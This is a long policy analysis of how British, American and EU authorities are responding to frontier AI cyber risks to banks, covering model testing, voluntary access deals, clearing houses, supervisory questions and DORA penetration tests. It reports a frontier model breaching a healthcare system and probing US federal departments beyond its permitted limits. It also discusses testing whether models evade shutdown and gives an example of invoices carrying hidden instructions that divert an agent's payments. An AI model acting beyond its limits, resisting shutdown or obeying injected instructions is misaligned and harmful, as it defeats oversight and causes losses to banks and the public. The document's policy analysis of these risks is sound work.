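In his letter to Hillier on 9 July, Bailey called restricted access to the most powerful models an important part of managing the risk, and said international cooperation needed to make more progress. He did not ask for pre-release testing in that letter either. Hillier had asked who was in charge of the response for financial services, and Bailey replied that regulators, government and national security bodies shared responsibility. The Treasury is the lead department for the sector's resilience.

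Five days later, in his Mansion House speech, Bailey called for "much stronger co-ordination" of testing before frontier models are widely released. He wanted countries to do this together because banks everywhere depend on systems that cross borders. Testing in Britain would do little to protect a British bank if a supplier in a country without testing brought the same model, and the same weakness, into the bank's systems.

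Bailey proposed two stages of testing. Public authorities would test a new model first, and he thought Britain was well placed for this because of AISI. The model would then go on to testing across critical national infrastructure, the systems a country can't do without, such as power, telecoms and payments. He gave this second stage only one sentence, but presumably the operators would use the model to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers could. This would resemble Project Glasswing, except that public authorities would have examined the model first and might have a say in who got it.

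Supervisors would learn from the first stage how dangerous a model is, and a bank would learn from the second which of its servers to fix that week.

Bailey made the proposal in a speech mostly about regulation and growth. He argued that regulation should start from a positive purpose, and that debating whether there is too much or too little of it in general wastes time. For AI, he described that purpose as safe, productive use. He went on to favor testing over formal rules, but he wasn't rejecting regulation as such.

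In July Connor Axiotes described the Bank's own cyber defences in the Daily Mail as unsophisticated. In his reply to the newspaper, Bailey called this "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous" but, for security reasons, would not describe the defences in detail. That is a sensible policy for a central bank, but it leaves the public relying on the Bank's word, much as supervisors have to rely on a developer's word when nobody else has tested its model.

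### Taking the argument to the G20

In August Bailey, as chair of the FSB, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He warned that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). The Financial Stability Board (2026) published the letter on 31 August, as the ministers and governors met in Asheville, North Carolina.

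According to the FSB's announcement, Bailey wanted governments to prioritize "appropriate steps" to help developers release their models safely and responsibly. This is vaguer than the Mansion House proposal, because a government could claim to have taken such steps by testing models itself, asking developers to test them, or publishing advice. Bailey may have been deliberately vague, since he was writing to governments that disagree about how far to regulate AI.

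The FSB said it was considering what it could do within its mandate and expertise. Its mandate is finance, as is the focus of its most concrete work on AI so far, a consultation it began in June on twelve sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. One of the practices covers cyber risk. The FSB can ask supervisors whether banks follow such practices, but it has no comparable relationship with the companies that build the models.

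### Testing and control before regulation

On 30 September Bailey published an article on the Bank's website about who governs frontier AI. In *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, Ingham (2026) quotes him: "a sensible starting point is rigorous model testing". He wanted tests both before and after deployment, so that "intervention is both possible and effective". He thought a more formal regulatory framework might emerge over time, but didn't think it was the right place to start.

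At the Mansion House in July, he had warned mainly that people could use AI to attack banks. He now also wrote that the most advanced models were improving themselves in a "closed loop", and that this could leave society less able to oversee them or step in. The Bank had been more cautious in its July report, where it said that models were speeding up parts of AI research but that fully autonomous self-improvement remained unproven.

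Recent incidents gave Bailey some reason for concern. The week before, OpenAI had paused testing of its frontier model because the model had breached Australia's public healthcare system and tried to break into several US federal departments, according to *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026). The model acted outside its permitted limits, which is different from improving itself, but the incidents support Bailey's point about intervention because somebody had to notice the problem and be able to stop the system.

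A trade press headline summed up the article as *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026), but the phrase "kill switch" makes the task sound simpler than it is. A test could check how long a developer takes to shut down a closed model, and whether the model can get around the shutdown. Developers cannot shut down open-weight models once people have downloaded them, which is a good argument for testing them before release.

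Testing for control also requires different experiments from AISI's hacking exercises. The tester might give the model an ordinary task, order it to stop halfway through, and check whether it does. Testers can't infer the result from how well the model hacks, so supervisors who ask for "testing" would need to say which kind they mean.

Bailey discussed AI again on 9 November in a lecture at the University of Zurich, though his main subject was the independence of central banks. He said that frontier AI had increased the risk of cyber attacks, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). He also warned that AI investment could threaten financial stability if profits disappoint or arrive late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Testing models would do little to reduce this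 second risk, because a model could pass every safety test and still earn less than investors had hoped.

### Access by agreement

Bailey's proposal depends on AISI getting models before their release, but AISI has no legal right to them. Leading developers have let it test their models voluntarily, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). By late September, the White House had exposed the weakness of this arrangement by asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

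Anthropic did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model. This was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access.

Although the American request on its face affected only the order of the tests, that order could determine whether AISI tested a model before its release. Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available to a group of US organisations without a British test, so any later test by AISI would come after the model was already in use. On 30 September, six days after Politico revealed the request, Bailey called for testing before deployment. By then AISI, which he had praised in July, could no longer count on testing the most important American models before they were deployed.

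The US government then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on a report in the Telegraph, says that American developers can again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. This access is voluntary, and a future request from Washington could end it again.

A British law could require companies to have their models tested before selling them in Britain, so that AISI would not have to rely on their goodwill. But such a law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1 in September, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. British banks could still have suffered if someone had stolen the model or misused it from abroad. To cover such cases, Britain would need an agreement with the United States, where most of these models are made. This supports Bailey's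 insistence on international coordination, although such an agreement would be hard to get.

### Can testing work without the power to act?

Because no British authority can block a release, a developer could cooperate fully with AISI, receive an alarming report and still release the model. On this view, Bailey's proposal would give the authorities better information about a danger but no power to prevent it.

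The Treasury Committee puts more weight on legal powers. It recommended designating major AI providers as critical third parties, which would bring some of them under the Bank's oversight, and urged the FPC to press the Treasury if progress was slow. But designation would give the Bank little control over releases. Breeden said in her April letter that an AI provider could qualify if a failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability. A model can help criminals break into banks without any such failure or disruption.

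Anthropic went further than Bailey by saying in June that it supported a government power to block unsafe models. The company had just lost the use of two products through an export control directive, so it had an interest in a more predictable process. Its position is still evidence that some developers would accept such a power.

Bailey argues for starting with tests because authorities have to understand these systems and trust their safeguards before they can govern them. Harding (2026), in *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*, similarly reports his view that understanding and control should come before regulation. This order makes practical sense because a rule that blocks dangerous models needs a threshold, and a poor test will misclassify many models.

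Suppose a law banned the release of any model that completes a certain simulated attack more than once in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would still pass about 15% of the time by chance, and a much weaker model, with a success rate of 5%, would fail about 9% of the time. If the testers made forty attempts and allowed up to four successes, the stronger model would pass only about 0.3% of the time, and the weaker one would fail about 5% of the time. These figures measure only the effect of chance, not whether the simulated attack resembles anything that would hurt a bank, which is harder to establish.

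This is a good argument against writing a precise limit into law too early, but a much weaker one against all regulation. A law could require developers to submit their models for testing, or to wait, say, thirty days after testing ends before releasing them, without setting a threshold for danger. It would only have to define which models it covers. Either requirement would protect the testing that Bailey wants to come first, and events in September showed that voluntary access may not last long enough to produce the measurements that later rules would need.

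The "testing first" approach may also delay regulation indefinitely if regulation has to wait until measurement is good enough. AISI has been testing models since 2023, and models have repeatedly become too capable for its tests, so the testers have to build harder exercises for each new generation. Bailey's suggestion that a framework may emerge over time doesn't address this problem.

Tests can still be useful without a power to block releases. A developer may delay a model voluntarily, especially if it expects the testers to publish their findings. Software makers can fix the flaws that a model is good at finding, and supervisors can give banks earlier deadlines. If AISI found that a new model could stop a bank's payments and the developer released it anyway, the Bank could order the banks it supervises to strengthen or isolate the systems at risk, but it could not delay the release.

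## The United States: voluntary model tests and bank examinations

In the United States, as in Britain, the government tests frontier models before release only when their developers agree. Security agencies lead these tests, and the bank regulators have no publicly stated role in them. The regulators examine how banks use AI and whether the banks can control it. The Treasury is the main link between the model tests and the bank examinations, because it shares responsibility for the tests and houses one of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

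### The June executive order

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on testing AI models on 2 June. He had delayed it in May because of concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, the government's electronic intelligence agency, designates models that score above a certain threshold as "covered frontier models".

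A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure, so they could include banks. The order states that none of this authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days of access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty days is plenty of time to run an existing benchmark, since the fastest run through AISI's hardest range took about five hours. It would be much harder to build a new test in that time if the model turned out to be too good for the old one. The order also sets no minimum period for trusted partners to have the model before its wider release, although a bank would need that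 time to find and patch its own flaws.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but creating a substantial system for reviewing models before release. Developers also have reasons to cooperate that aren't in the order. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government issued the export control directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models. Officials can also favour cooperative companies when they award contracts and research funding.

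### A clearing house for software flaws

The order also required the Treasury to form a clearing house for software vulnerabilities. It coordinates the search for flaws, confirms that they are real and helps distribute the most urgent patches first, but it doesn't test models. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun to take in reports.

Suppose 40 banks use frontier models to search the same payment program, and each finds 25 of its 30 serious flaws. The program's maker receives 1,000 reports about at most 30 flaws and has to sort through them before it knows which flaws to fix first. A clearing house could merge the duplicates, or ask one bank to search this program while the others search something else.

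But Gold Eagle can't make anyone fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that it mainly coordinates, and that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. A list of serious unpatched flaws would be very valuable to an attacker, and federal agencies have had trouble keeping intruders out. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reported that FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, took some systems offline in late November after a break-in.

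Banks may also hesitate to report what they find. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that disclosing vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A report might show, for instance, that the bank knew about a flaw three weeks before criminals used it. Staying out could also become awkward, because regulators may eventually see taking part, or at least considering the information, as sound practice, according to *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

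In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but said Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Even that would be useful to a small bank with more patches than its staff can install.

### The White House checkpoint and CAISI

In early August the administration said it had completed the voluntary testing scheme, and officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies to discuss it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements after the meeting and did not publish the scheme. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly seen a draft and asked the government not to interfere with A/B testing (comparing two versions of a model)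 during development. The White House accepted the request. If a comparison involves real users, some could be using a version the government has not tested.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could use a detailed hacking benchmark to improve their own models. But five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask for a public framework. They asked how officials would decide whether a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal.

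The scheme reportedly excludes open models, so it gives banks no early warning about the models that are hardest to control.

The government was already testing models before the order. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate their models before release for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI is AISI's American counterpart and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

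The June order doesn't name CAISI and lists NIST only among the bodies to consult. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the new scheme might build on CAISI's evaluations, but in August the White House was still settling NIST's role. The choice of agency could affect what banks learn, because CAISI and AISI published their scores for the Chinese model Kimi K3, while a classified NSA assessment would be closed to banks.

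According to the order, the agencies should share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This provision doesn't mention banks, the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks. The Treasury will presumably see the results because it helps run the scheme, and it could pass a warning to the OCC. It is not publicly known whether the Fed and the FDIC will see the results.

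Banks may be more likely to get access to a model than to its test results. The order directs CISA to help critical infrastructure operators, including community banks, get security tools, which can include covered frontier models where appropriate. A community bank could then search its own systems for flaws, but it would still not know how the model compared with the one criminals were using.

### Could banks treat the test as a seal of approval?

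PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggested that banks and other regulated companies could soon treat the voluntary review almost as a seal of inspection. This is plausible because banks have to compare AI suppliers, and a government test sounds more convincing than a supplier's own promises.

However, the order doesn't define what counts as passing. The benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking, and a high score makes it a covered model. A high score could be good or bad for a bank, because the same skill can help the bank find flaws in its own code and help criminals attack it. The government also doesn't approve a model at the end of the 30 days, because the order gives it no power to refuse. A "government-tested" label would show only that officials had examined the model.

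Even from a clear result on a model's hacking ability, a bank would learn little about the risks of many of the ways it might use the model. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent pay suppliers' invoices of up to $10,000. Fraudsters send it 1,000 invoices a year containing hidden instructions to pay a different account. If this works on 2% of them, the bank makes 20 fraudulent payments and loses up to $200,000. This could happen even if the model is very bad at breaking into networks. The loss also depends on the bank's choices, such as the payment limit and whether an employee checks new account numbers.

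| What a bank might want to know | Would a hacking score help? | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| How much could this model help criminals? | Yes, but the bank also needs to know how well the safeguards work | Government or other outside testers |
| Can the model find flaws in the bank's software? | Partly | The bank, by trying it |
| Can outsiders trick the bank's AI agent into paying them? | Very little | The bank, by testing the agent with its real permissions |
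| Does the agent stop when staff tell it to? | No | The bank and its supplier |
| Can criminals get into the bank's network? | Very little | Testers who attack the bank with its permission |

Campus Technology adds that customers will not know which tests the government ran, what counted as passing or how one model compares with another. So a bank that relied on the label would struggle to tell an examiner what it had learned from it.

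### What examiners ask banks

Bank examiners have been asking about AI since at least the spring. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters story from June, reports that the OCC and the Fed were asking banks to map how they use AI in higher-risk areas, including lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners asked whether an AI tool could access or infer information it wasn't supposed to have. They also asked how banks would leave a supplier after a safety breach, whether they had "kill switches" and who had the authority to intervene.

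An examiner needs to ask how a bank would carry on without an AI agent, as well as how quickly its kill switch can stop the agent. Suppose the agent screens 5,000 payments an hour, and the staff who would replace it can check 200 an hour. If the bank switches the agent off, 4,800 payments will be waiting after one hour, unless the bank lets them through unchecked.

In October, Anand and colleagues reported that three top regulators, including the Fed, were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. A Chinese-language summary, CFi.CN's *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), names the other two as the OCC and the FDIC, and says the regulators also asked whether banks could audit how an agent had reached its decisions.

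The risk from Chinese technology depends on how a bank uses it. If the bank sends customer data to a Chinese company's online service, it has to consider who can read that data. If it downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the data can stay inside the bank, but the bank has to check the model for hidden weaknesses itself, probably with little help from the developer. The White House scheme reportedly excludes open models, so the examiners' question covers some of what the scheme leaves out.

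Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, stressed the importance of balancing AI's risks and benefits in an April speech to financial firms and regulators (U.S. Treasury, 2026). In May she said that banks were relying on existing risk-management frameworks, and that regulators should assess whether the guidance they give banks was "fit for the future" (The Daily Record).

On 1 December Bowman told a House committee that the Fed works "very closely" with the financial sector to understand how firms use AI models to find and patch vulnerabilities, according to Bracken. At the same hearing, the heads of the OCC and the FDIC mainly described how they protect their own systems. The OCC's security also matters to banks because its databases contain its evaluations of them, which could help an attacker choose a target.

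### Why the validation guidance leaves out AI agents

American regulators have long expected banks to validate the models they rely on. On 17 April the OCC (2026), with the Fed and the FDIC, replaced the existing guidance, partly to reduce what it considered unnecessary burden. The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The reason, quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

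Conventional models are easier to validate. If a credit model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. A total of 320 defaults would be more than eight standard deviations above the prediction, so either the model is wrong or the economy has changed.

An AI agent may take ten steps to handle one complaint. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only about 90% of the time. The worst mistakes may also be too rare to show up in an ordinary test. To be 95% confident that an agent makes a disastrous payment in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, a bank would need about 30,000 realistic test tasks with no such payment, because (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05. If the supplier updates the model, the bank may have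 to repeat the test.

These difficulties help explain why the regulators left agents out, but they also make guidance more valuable to banks. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to deal with the risks even if fast progress makes definitive guidance impractical. In April the regulators also said they planned to formally request information on how banks use generative and agentic AI. Such a request is often a first step towards rules or guidance.

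The OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (4 November 2026) partly filled the gap by giving examiners a framework for assessing generative and agentic AI. The title is the administration's new term for AI in general, not only for machines that outperform humans.

The OCC (2026) advises examiners to focus more on what could go wrong than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Riskier uses may need tighter limits, closer human oversight and more independent validation. "Independent" here presumably means separate from the staff who built or run the bank's system. The bank may still have to trust the developer's own tests of the underlying model.

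The framework doesn't set new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). So examiners know what to ask, but banks still have no agreed standard for how reliable an AI agent must be. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also received questions and risk tiers from their umbrella group in September.

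### Are the existing powers enough?

Federal regulators prefer broad principles to detailed rules because AI changes faster than they can write rules. Reuters' sources said in June that formal guidance could quickly become outdated. For example, a rule that an employee must approve every action an AI agent takes might work for ten actions a day but not for ten thousand.

State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their September letter with the federal agencies' decision to exclude agentic AI from their guidance. The OCC's framework, published about six weeks later, addresses part of this criticism but is not binding on banks.

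In October Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to scrap new limits on bank examiners. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the limits make it harder to criticise a bank formally and to escalate that criticism, and she warned that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks. In an earlier letter to Bowman, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Democrats had complained that the Fed was cutting its supervision staff by 30%.

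Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* explains that under the new policies, the OCC wants examiners to focus on problems that materially affect a bank's safety or its compliance with the law. The OCC can still be stricter with large or complex banks than with community banks. The focus on material problems is reasonable because writing up every missing document can waste the time of staff who should be installing patches.

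But materiality is hard to judge when the technology is new. Suppose an examiner finds that a bank would need two days to shut down its AI agent if the agent went wrong, which has never happened. The examiner would have little past data to show how serious the delay is. If examiners need strong evidence of danger before they can object, they may have to wait for an accident.

In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. He is probably right, since examiners can ask to see a bank's tests and press it to fix weak controls. But this works only if enough examiners understand AI and are free to object when they find a problem, so Harker's argument depends partly on the outcome of Warren's dispute with the regulators. The examiners' tools also don't cover the developer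 of a model that criminals use to attack a bank.

### What the bills in Congress would change

Congress could make model tests compulsory. In early December it had three major proposals on frontier AI before it, none yet law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

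A pass would mean more under Schiff's bill than under the June order, because the government could refuse to give one. But it would still cover only the dangers that the Commerce regulator chose to test for. To protect banks, that regulator would have to examine how a model could disrupt payments, and warn the Fed early enough for banks to patch their systems before the model is released.

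## The euro area: action plans from banks and a planned EU testing capacity

The European Union's AI Act lets officials examine a frontier model and restrict its sale, a power that Britain lacks. But in the summer of 2026 the EU had no testing body comparable to AISI, and nearly all the leading developers were abroad. In response, on 7 July the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) issued a warning, the ECB wrote to the chief executives of large banks, and the European Commission announced a plan that included testing frontier models before release. The banks had until the end of October to act, and the Commission expects its testing capacity to start operating in 2027.

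### The ESRB's evidence

The ESRB monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, and brings together the ECB, national central banks, supervisors and the Commission. In June its General Board rated systemic cyber risk "severe", up from "elevated" in March, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

The test results behind the warning came from Britain's AISI. The European Systemic Risk Board's July report used results from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Models released at the end of 2025 had completed an average of 34% of a 32-step attack on the network, or about 11 steps, while the newest could finish it. The Board acknowledged having little data on the models' real-world performance, but considered the available evidence consistent.

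The Board also pointed out that the developers had mainly trained these models to write good code, not to find weaknesses in it. It inferred that a model trained specifically to find flaws could be even better at it. It also expected other models of similar ability to follow soon, and they already have.

The Board was most concerned about time. Researchers who find a serious flaw often give the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before they publish. Banks then usually had more time, because experts took days or weeks to write a working exploit. The newest models can reportedly work backwards from a patch to an exploit in much less than a day. If a bank needs five days to test the patch, attackers have at least four days to use the exploit, even if the bank does everything right.

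The report includes three invented scenarios, with no probabilities attached:

- Criminals rob smaller banks and crypto firms, and worried customers move their deposits to larger banks.
- Foreign intelligence services hide inside large banks and central banks for months, copying information without disrupting anything.
- A hostile state attacks payment and settlement systems, spreads false information at the same time, and leaks its AI model so that criminals can join in.

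In the second and third scenarios, European defenders do worse because they lack comparable models. This is plausible, but it is an assumption. A bank can also detect many intruders with good logs and attentive staff.

### Dependence on developers abroad

The Board counted only one prominent developer inside the EU, the French company Mistral. Most of the others were American, and some were Chinese. The Board expected governments to treat models that are good at hacking as a matter of national security, and possibly to restrict their export, as they once did with encryption. A foreign government could then use access to the models to put pressure on Europe. Without access, European banks would find flaws in their own systems later than their competitors would, and if investors noticed, the banks might have to pay more to borrow.

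The American controls on Anthropic's models in June showed that this could happen, but they ended about a week before the Board published its report. Since October, European banks have been able to apply for access to Anthropic's newest models. So the danger now is more that Europe will get these models late, or suddenly lose access to them, than that it will never get them.

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) calls for measures to give the EU and its member states timely and proportionate access to new models. It says these measures should draw on the expertise of the three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and markets. The ESRB opposes giving access only to certain types of institution or selected countries, because this would split the EU's single market in finance.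 To help smaller firms, which struggle to pay for specialists, its report suggests extending the industry's joint defence initiatives to the use of frontier models.

The proposals for evaluating models are much less developed. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) proposed no testing programme and described the interpretation and enforcement of the AI Act as "possible avenues" for addressing some of its concerns. In its warning, the ESRB asks financial authorities to consider closer cooperation alongside their existing testing frameworks, but its examples are all tests of institutions rather than models. A warning also has less force than a formal ESRB recommendation, because authorities must either follow a recommendation or explain why they haven't.

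### What the ECB asked of banks

The ECB could be more demanding, because it directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, told the banks' chief executives to assess the new threat without delay and to send their supervisors an action plan by 31 October. According to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026), the ECB based the request on DORA, so it needed no new law.

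Each plan had to set out concrete measures, with the money, staff and deadlines for them and who was responsible. In the short term, banks had to patch faster, get better at detecting intruders, and check that their suppliers could keep up. Over the longer term, they had to replace outdated systems and improve their ability to recover. Buch also told them to deal with weaknesses that supervisors had already found, including those from the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test.

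The ECB set out the order in which banks should protect their systems. A bank first needs a list of what it runs, including suppliers' software and open-source components. It should then protect the systems that outsiders can reach from the internet, followed by its cloud services and its own data centres, with particular attention to critical internal systems and security tools.

Suppose a bank finds the same flaw in the gateway its staff use to log in from home, in a cloud store of customer documents, and in an internal server that releases payments. Under the ECB's order, the bank would fix the gateway first, because an attacker can reach it directly. But Buch also told banks to assume that attackers will get past the outer defences, and that some threats start inside. The bank therefore can't leave the payment server unpatched for long. Until then, strictly limiting which machines can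 connect to the server should reduce the danger.

The banks' own use of AI makes the list harder to compile. More than 90% of banks under the ECB's supervision use AI tools and 85% use generative AI, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro area finance ministers. These tools may be part of customer services, internal programs or suppliers' products, where the security team can easily overlook them.

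The ECB told the ministers on 9 November that it was assessing the plans and would share good practices with the industry. It has not yet published any findings from the plans. Walker reported deficiencies at 92% of lenders, but that figure comes from the ECB's annual review of banks and doesn't measure the quality of the new plans.

The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) are also asking the critical technology suppliers they oversee under DORA how they manage AI-enabled cyber risks, according to GRC Report's *European Financial Regulators Back ESRB Warning on Frontier AI Cyber Risks*. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports that the ESAs are working with national authorities to clarify what they expect of financial firms.

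### When careful procedures slow down defence

Some of the delay in patching comes from rules that financial firms must follow. The European Systemic Risk Board acknowledged that the structured procedures required for testing and approving changes can slow firms' defence.

Suppose 120 patches arrive each week and a bank's staff can test 40. After four weeks, 320 patches are waiting. Now suppose that each week the bank gives 30 of the most urgent patches a shorter check that takes a fifth of the usual work. Those 30 take as much work as 6 ordinary patches, which leaves time for 34 others, so the bank installs 64 a week. The most exposed systems get their patches quickly, but the backlog still grows by 56 a week. Even minor flaws in the backlog matter, because a model may be able to combine several of them into one serious attack.

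Buch answered this objection partly by asking for faster procedures that put emergency fixes and exposed systems first, and for supplier contracts that allow such procedures. DORA's detailed rules already let a bank install emergency changes first and review and approve them afterwards. Buch also postponed the ECB's annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and offered to consider delaying inspections and less urgent repairs case by case. Such delays free up staff, which many banks probably need more than new rules.

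The ECB still expects banks to keep their systems stable while they patch faster. It told boards to review how much risk they accept, including from more frequent patching, but didn't say how many extra outages it would tolerate. A cautious bank may therefore test patches for longer than it should, because a failed patch is easier to blame on somebody than an attack that might have happened anyway.

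### A simulated attack under DORA

An action plan describes what a bank intends to do. DORA also requires the most important banks to test whether their defences work, through threat-led penetration tests of their live systems. The stages below follow the law and its detailed rules, with an invented bank as the example.

After the authority tells the bank that a test is due, a small control team inside the bank first proposes which critical services and systems to include. Our bank chooses instant payments and online banking, and the authority has to approve the choice. The security staff who will face the attack don't know about the test. A supplier that runs part of the service has to take part, and several banks that share a supplier can test it together.

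Next, an outside company gathers threat intelligence. It works out who might attack this bank and how, and looks for information that criminals could find, such as leaked passwords or job advertisements that name the bank's software. The control team then selects at least three attack scenarios. One of them can involve a forward-looking or fictional threat, so a bank could include an attacker with an AI model that criminals don't have yet.

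The simulated attack lasts at least twelve weeks. At our bank, the testers get in through a contractor's remote connection and spend three weeks looking for a way to the payment system. If they get stuck, the control team can give them help, such as a working login, so that they don't spend the whole test trying to get in. The control team can also pause the attack if it threatens real customers.

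After the test, the bank's security staff learn about it, and they and the testers write reports and replay the attack together. The replay can show, for example, that the bank's software raised an alarm but an employee dismissed it as false. The bank then has to send the authority a remediation plan that explains each weakness, its cause, and how and when the bank will fix it.

Finally, the authority issues an attestation confirming that the test followed the rules, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept it. The attestation doesn't certify that the bank is secure, and a bank that lost control of its payment system during the test can still receive one.

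In principle, the rules cover banks that authorities classify as systemically important, globally or in their own country, as well as other important firms such as clearing houses. Authorities can add or exempt firms according to their risk. The large banks that the ECB supervises must hire outside testers. Each bank selects and pays its testers, but the authority follows the test and receives a summary of the findings.

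### A three-year interval

Banks covered by these rules must complete such a test at least every three years, although their supervisor can change the interval. A bank that finished one in March 2026, just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, may not have to finish another until March 2029. OpenAI alone released four main versions of its models between April and December 2026.

AISI estimates that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean about 200-fold growth in three years. At its earlier estimate of eight months, the growth would be about 23-fold. Neither trend can be relied on to last that long, but at either rate, a three-year-old simulated attack would probably be a poor guide to current attackers.

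Running a full simulated attack on every bank each time a developer releases a model isn't realistic. The preparation, attack and follow-up can easily take a year, and the number of skilled testers is limited. Repeating part of a bank's last attack with the newest model would take fewer resources. DORA already requires yearly tests of the systems that support critical services, although these can be much simpler than a full simulated attack.

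### What each kind of test can reveal

A simulated attack on a bank can reveal weaknesses that no test of an AI model could, such as an employee who dismisses alarms, a contractor with too much access, or a backup that takes three days to restore.

A successful break-in proves that there was a way into the bank, but stopping the attackers in all three scenarios is only moderate evidence that there isn't one. If the scenarios are independent, a bank that would stop only half of such attacks still has a 12.5% chance of stopping all three, and a bank that would stop 80% has about a 51% chance.

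It is also hard to learn much about an AI model this way. If testers using a new model break into the bank, they may have succeeded because of the model, their own skill, or a badly configured server. A model test avoids this problem by giving several models the same tasks. It can also show whether a model's safeguards stop a criminal from using it, which a bank can't learn by testing its own defences.

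A supervisor could combine the two by letting testers repeat the same attack during the replay, first with last year's model and then with the newest one. The bank would learn which of its weaknesses the new model makes easier to exploit. The repeated attack wouldn't fairly test whether security staff would notice it, because they would already know about it.

### What the AI Act lets the AI Office demand

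The Commission's AI Office oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models based on their capabilities. Developers outside the EU must follow the rules if they put their models on the EU market.

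| What the AI Office can demand | When |
|---|---|
| That the developer tests the model, including by attacking it, and reduces systemic risks | For every model with systemic risk |
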